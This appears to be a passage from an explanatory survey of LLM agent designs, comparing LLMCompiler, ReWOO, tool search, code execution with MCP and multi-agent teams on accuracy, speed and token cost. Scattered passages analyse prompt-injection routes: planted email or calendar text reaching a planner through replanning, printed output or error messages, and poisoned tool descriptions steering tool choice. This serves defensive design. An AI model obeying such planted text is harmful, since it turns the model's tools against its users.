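Planning ahead also shows which calls don't depend on each other. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (Kim, Moon and colleagues, 2023) describes LLMCompiler, a system that uses this to save time. Suppose a user asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to rise to exceed Apple's. LLMCompiler's planner lists two searches and a calculation that needs both results. Ordinary software then runs the searches at the same time and starts the calculation when both have finished.

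With OpenAI's GPT models, LLMCompiler compared with ReAct as follows:

| Questions | Accuracy, ReAct | Accuracy, LLMCompiler | Speed-up | Cost reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two things (HotpotQA) | 62.5% | 62.0% | 1.8 times | 3.4 times |
| Recommend a film, with eight searches | 72.5% | 77.1% | 3.7 times | 6.7 times |
| Search, then calculate (ParallelQA) | 89.1% | 89.4% | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |

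The accuracy gain of about 9% in the paper's summary comes from Meta's Llama 2 on ParallelQA, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 68.1%. With ReAct, Llama 2 repeated the same call in about a fifth of the examples. With the GPT models, the two systems were about equally accurate on two of the three sets, so most of the benefit was higher speed and lower cost.

Some of this benefit doesn't require a full plan. An OpenAI feature that lets a model request several tool calls in one reply made the agent 1.6 to 2.8 times faster than ReAct while keeping the ordinary loop. The model still had to read the results before it could request calls that depended on them.

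LLMCompiler can also send results back to the planner for a new plan. In the Game of 24, a player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers, and the best next move depends on which combinations look promising. With replanning, GPT-4 solved 75% of the puzzles in 84 seconds on average, while an earlier method solved 74% in 241 seconds. In an agent that reads email, sending results back would also let planted text reach the planner.

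### What newer models change

Part of ReAct's trouble in 2023 came from a 4,096-token context limit, and current models can read far more. Prompt caching also reduces ReWOO's price advantage. Much of ReWOO's saving on HotpotQA came from avoiding ReAct's repetition of six worked examples at every step. Caching lowers the price of such repeated text, but Xu and colleagues charged every token at full price.

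Tests of advance planning with newer models give mixed results. Baya completed more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same operations but was much slower, and COBRA completed fewer tasks than an ordinary agent. Both systems also enforce security and write full programs instead of ReWOO's simple lists, so neither test isolates the effect of advance planning. Still, the results give little reason to expect the accuracy gains of 2023 to carry over to every kind of task.

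### Surprises, missing information and failed calls

The 2023 question sets suited advance planning because the steps were easy to guess from the question. Xu and colleagues give a counterexample from ALFWorld, a simulated household. The agent has to put a vase in a safe, and the vase could be in or on any of 26 other pieces of furniture. An ordinary agent searches until it finds a vase, which takes about 13 or 14 searches on average if there is only one and it is equally likely to be in any of these places. A ReWOO plan has to include all 26 searches in advance.

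A program can do better than a list here because it can loop until it finds the vase. This works because the planner knows in advance what would count as success. Hu and colleagues describe software engineering as harder because each result determines what the agent should try next, as with the failing tests described earlier.

A program can be written to handle predictable failures, for example by retrying a calendar service after a timeout. But it can't adapt to an unexpected error, such as the retired address in the billing example. An ordinary agent can read the error message and try something else, and this ability is worth the agent's extra tokens in work where unexpected errors are common.

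### Reading a result or writing code to read it

An agent that separates planning from data must get facts out of tool results, either by having a model read them or by running code that searches them. *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?* (Kate, Rizk and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on 1,298 questions about topics such as hotel rooms, car rentals and company filings. The tool results were in JSON, a format that stores data as nested lists and named fields. Their average length ranged from about 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the service.

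Some questions required a single value, such as the size of a particular room. Others required *filtering*, such as listing all hotels with free parking, or *aggregation*, which combines entries, for instance by adding them up. Of the 15 models, 13 did better overall when they wrote code, but 10 did better on single-value questions when they answered directly.

The results for GPT-4o show how much the type of question matters. This is what happened to its answers when it switched from reading to writing code:

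| Type of question | Became right | Became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single value | 1% | 14% |
| Filtering | 26% | 8% |
| Aggregation | 40% | 2% |

Even so, the best accuracy under either method was only about 76%. Models often took the right kind of value from the wrong record or confused fields with similar names.

Models were less accurate when they read longer results directly. When Kate and colleagues increased the length from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 7% for GPT-4o and by 91% for Mistral Large, the most affected model. In another test, they used the correct answers to remove everything in the result that wasn't needed to answer the question. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. A real system wouldn't have the correct answers, so these gains are an upper limit on what better filtering could achieve.

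The advantage of code may depend on how the models are prompted. When Kate and colleagues told the models to reason step by step and scored the answers more leniently, 10 of the 15 models did better at aggregation by answering directly than by using code. Step-by-step reasoning is now common, so the case for code may be weaker for current models than the main results suggest. The study also tested single questions rather than whole agent tasks.

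The models wrote the best code when they could see the full tool result as well as a schema listing its fields and their types. Their code was worse when they saw a shortened sample, and worse still when they saw only the schema. For example, a schema may list a price as text without showing that every price starts with "USD", so code that expects a number will fail. This matters for secure designs because a planner that must not see untrusted data has only the schema to work from. Developers can reduce these errors by documenting the exact format of each tool's results.

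Giving the model less to write can also prevent mistakes. *Less Is More* (2026) considers a chatbot that answers questions about a program's source code by searching it with a specialised query language. Language models often get the syntax of such languages wrong, so the paper argues for having the model fill in a fixed set of fields, which ordinary code then turns into a query. This resembles the schemas that protect a privileged model from free text, although the purpose here is accuracy.

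### More tools, more mistakes

An agent can also make mistakes because it has too many tools. Xu and colleagues started with two tools for HotpotQA and added others one by one. Accuracy rose temporarily when they added Google search, but it fell overall. They examined 20 questions that ReWOO answered correctly with two tools and incorrectly with seven. In 17 of them, the agent had misused a tool, in one case by looking for a celebrity on Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses.

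Tool definitions also take up space in the context window. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform*, a post from November 2025, describes an agent connected to five services with 58 tools, whose definitions fill about 55,000 tokens before the user sends a request. If the agent then makes twenty calls one at a time, the model processes these definitions again on each call. This adds 1.1 million tokens, mostly billed at the cached price if caching works.

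Anthropic's remedy is *tool search*. The model starts with a search function and a few common tools, and loads other tool definitions only when it searches for them. In Anthropic's example, this cut the context at the start of a task from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700. In the company's internal tests with large tool libraries, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% with Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% with the newer Opus 4.5.

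These are a developer's measurements of its own product, and the post doesn't describe the tests in detail. The gain was much smaller for the better model, which suggests that newer models handle long tool lists better. Anthropic expects less benefit for agents that have fewer than ten tools or use their tools in every session, because each search adds a step.

An agent can choose the right tool but still get the arguments wrong, for example when the tool's definition lists a date as text without specifying the format. In Anthropic's tests, adding sample calls to tool definitions raised accuracy on calls with complicated arguments from 72% to 90%. The samples make the definitions longer, which reduces the token savings from tool search.

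Tool search may make some poisoned descriptions less dangerous, since a description can't affect the model if it is never loaded. But the search compares the request with names and descriptions that the tools' developers wrote. A malicious developer could write a description that matches many requests, much as QuickRide's description influenced which ride-hailing app the agent chose.

### Letting code carry the data

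Another post from the same month, Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, proposes that agents call tools from code. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy the transcript of a two-hour meeting from Google Drive into a customer record. Ordinarily, the model reads the transcript and then rewrites it in the call that updates the record, which could add 50,000 tokens and introduce copying errors. With code, the model writes a few lines that move the transcript from one tool to the other, and never reads it.

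The post reports that, in one favourable example, this approach reduces token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. Part of that saving comes from loading fewer tool definitions. In the company's tests on complex research tasks, calling tools from code reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on one benchmark and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another.

Calling tools from code should save the most when a task involves many similar calls. Anthropic describes a manager who wants to know which of 20 team members exceeded their travel budgets. An ordinary agent might make 20 calls and read more than 2,000 expenses. A program can fetch all the expenses at once, add them up and return only the names of the two or three people who overspent. For a single call with a short result, writing and running a program is mostly extra work.

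Sezer (2025), in *Code Execution with MCP*, reports an outside test in which code execution reduced total tokens by 77.4% but made the agent 7% slower. Both versions succeeded every time, so the tasks were too easy to show whether code execution also improves reliability. Willison thought the idea was sound but noted that Anthropic had published no code for others to run.

### Saving tokens and enforcing security

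Moving data by code resembles the secure designs in that a tool result can go from one call to the next without passing through the planning model. Unlike in the secure designs, though, the planning model can read the result if the program prints it.

In Anthropic's design, the model reads whatever its code prints or returns, and can then write more code. Suppose a user asks the calendar assistant to find a free hour next week. If the program prints only the free hours, the title of a planted calendar entry never reaches the model. But the design doesn't prevent the model from writing a program that prints the entries for the model to check, which puts the planted text in the context of a model that has tools. The planted text can also reach the model by accident, when a program fails and the error message quotes the data.

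| Design | What the planning model reads from tools | What enforces this |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | Every result | Nothing |
| ReWOO | Nothing | The plan is complete before any tool runs |
| LLMCompiler with replanning | Results returned for the new plan | Nothing |
| Anthropic's code execution | Whatever the code prints or returns | Nothing, because the model writes the code |
| CaMeL | No untrusted values | The interpreter |

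Xu and colleagues built ReWOO to save tokens and didn't test it against attacks. Its structure is essentially plan-then-execute, so planted text shouldn't be able to add a call to its plan. But its placeholders carry no labels, so an attacker could still corrupt the values in later calls.

Anthropic's proposal could also enforce some limits. The software between the model and its tools would replace email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, and restore the real values only when they go to another tool. It would do this whatever the model's code prints. The model wouldn't see the private data that the software recognises, but it could still see planted instructions. The same software could also apply fixed rules about where data may go.

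Calling tools from code adds some security work. The model's code needs a sandbox, resource limits, and monitoring. A checkpoint must also inspect each call the code makes, since a single program can make dozens. Anthropic's platform allows this inspection because the code pauses at each call to a developer's tool and sends the developer's software an ordinary request.

Enforcing security doesn't reliably reduce token use. CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent on AgentDojo, even though it also plans before reading. AgentDojo's tasks take only three or four steps, so there is little rereading to avoid, and the savings probably don't offset the tokens used by CaMeL's more elaborate planning.

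### Dividing the work among agents

Developers can also split a task among several agents, each with its own context. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested when this helps by running nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Single agents and small teams used the same tools and did roughly the same total amount of work.

In an *independent* team, the agents work alone, and software joins their answers together without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, an agent called the orchestrator assigns the work and reviews what comes back. Kim and colleagues also tried *decentralised* teams, in which all the agents exchange messages, and a hybrid of the last two. These are the average success rates for a single agent and two kinds of team:

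| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | About 55% | 63.1% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | About 56% | 62.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | About 21% | 31.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, the average relative change was -0.3%, with results ranging from +80.8% to -70.0%. Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One agent can study the news about a merger while others read the official filings and assess the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the previous one. To make a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the stone and crafts the wall. A team may assign one agent to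 the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone can already see, then use up its budget exchanging messages.

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times, because an orchestrator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer. These figures are estimates, based on token use, of the extra work that coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Averaged over the six benchmarks, independent teams failed about 62% of tasks and single agents 54.5%, so the independent teams' failure rate was about 1.1 times that of single agents.

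Reviewing work can still be useful, and centralised teams beat independent ones on five of the six benchmarks. But centralised teams also exchange messages that independent teams don't, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from catching errors. In the researchers' statistical model, error amplification didn't significantly predict performance once they accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

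Kim and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that teams tend not to help once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of tasks. If so, teams will become less useful for any given task as models improve. The rule has exceptions even in their own data. On the office tasks, decentralised teams reached 66.4%, slightly above the single agent's 62.9%. Their full model explains only about 37% of the variation in new cases, but it predicted the best arrangement in 87% of held-out cases, which is more useful to a developer than predicting the exact success rate.

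The results for bug fixing and command-line tasks come from only 20 tasks per combination of model and team, so small differences mean little. The agents in a team also have to share a fixed budget, so each can do less work. A developer willing to pay more might get better results from the same team.

Larger teams of agents cost more to run. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in teams of agents that build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total use kept rising as the team grew. The developer pays for the total, so a team of eight is a good choice only if it finishes sooner or builds something better than a smaller team would.
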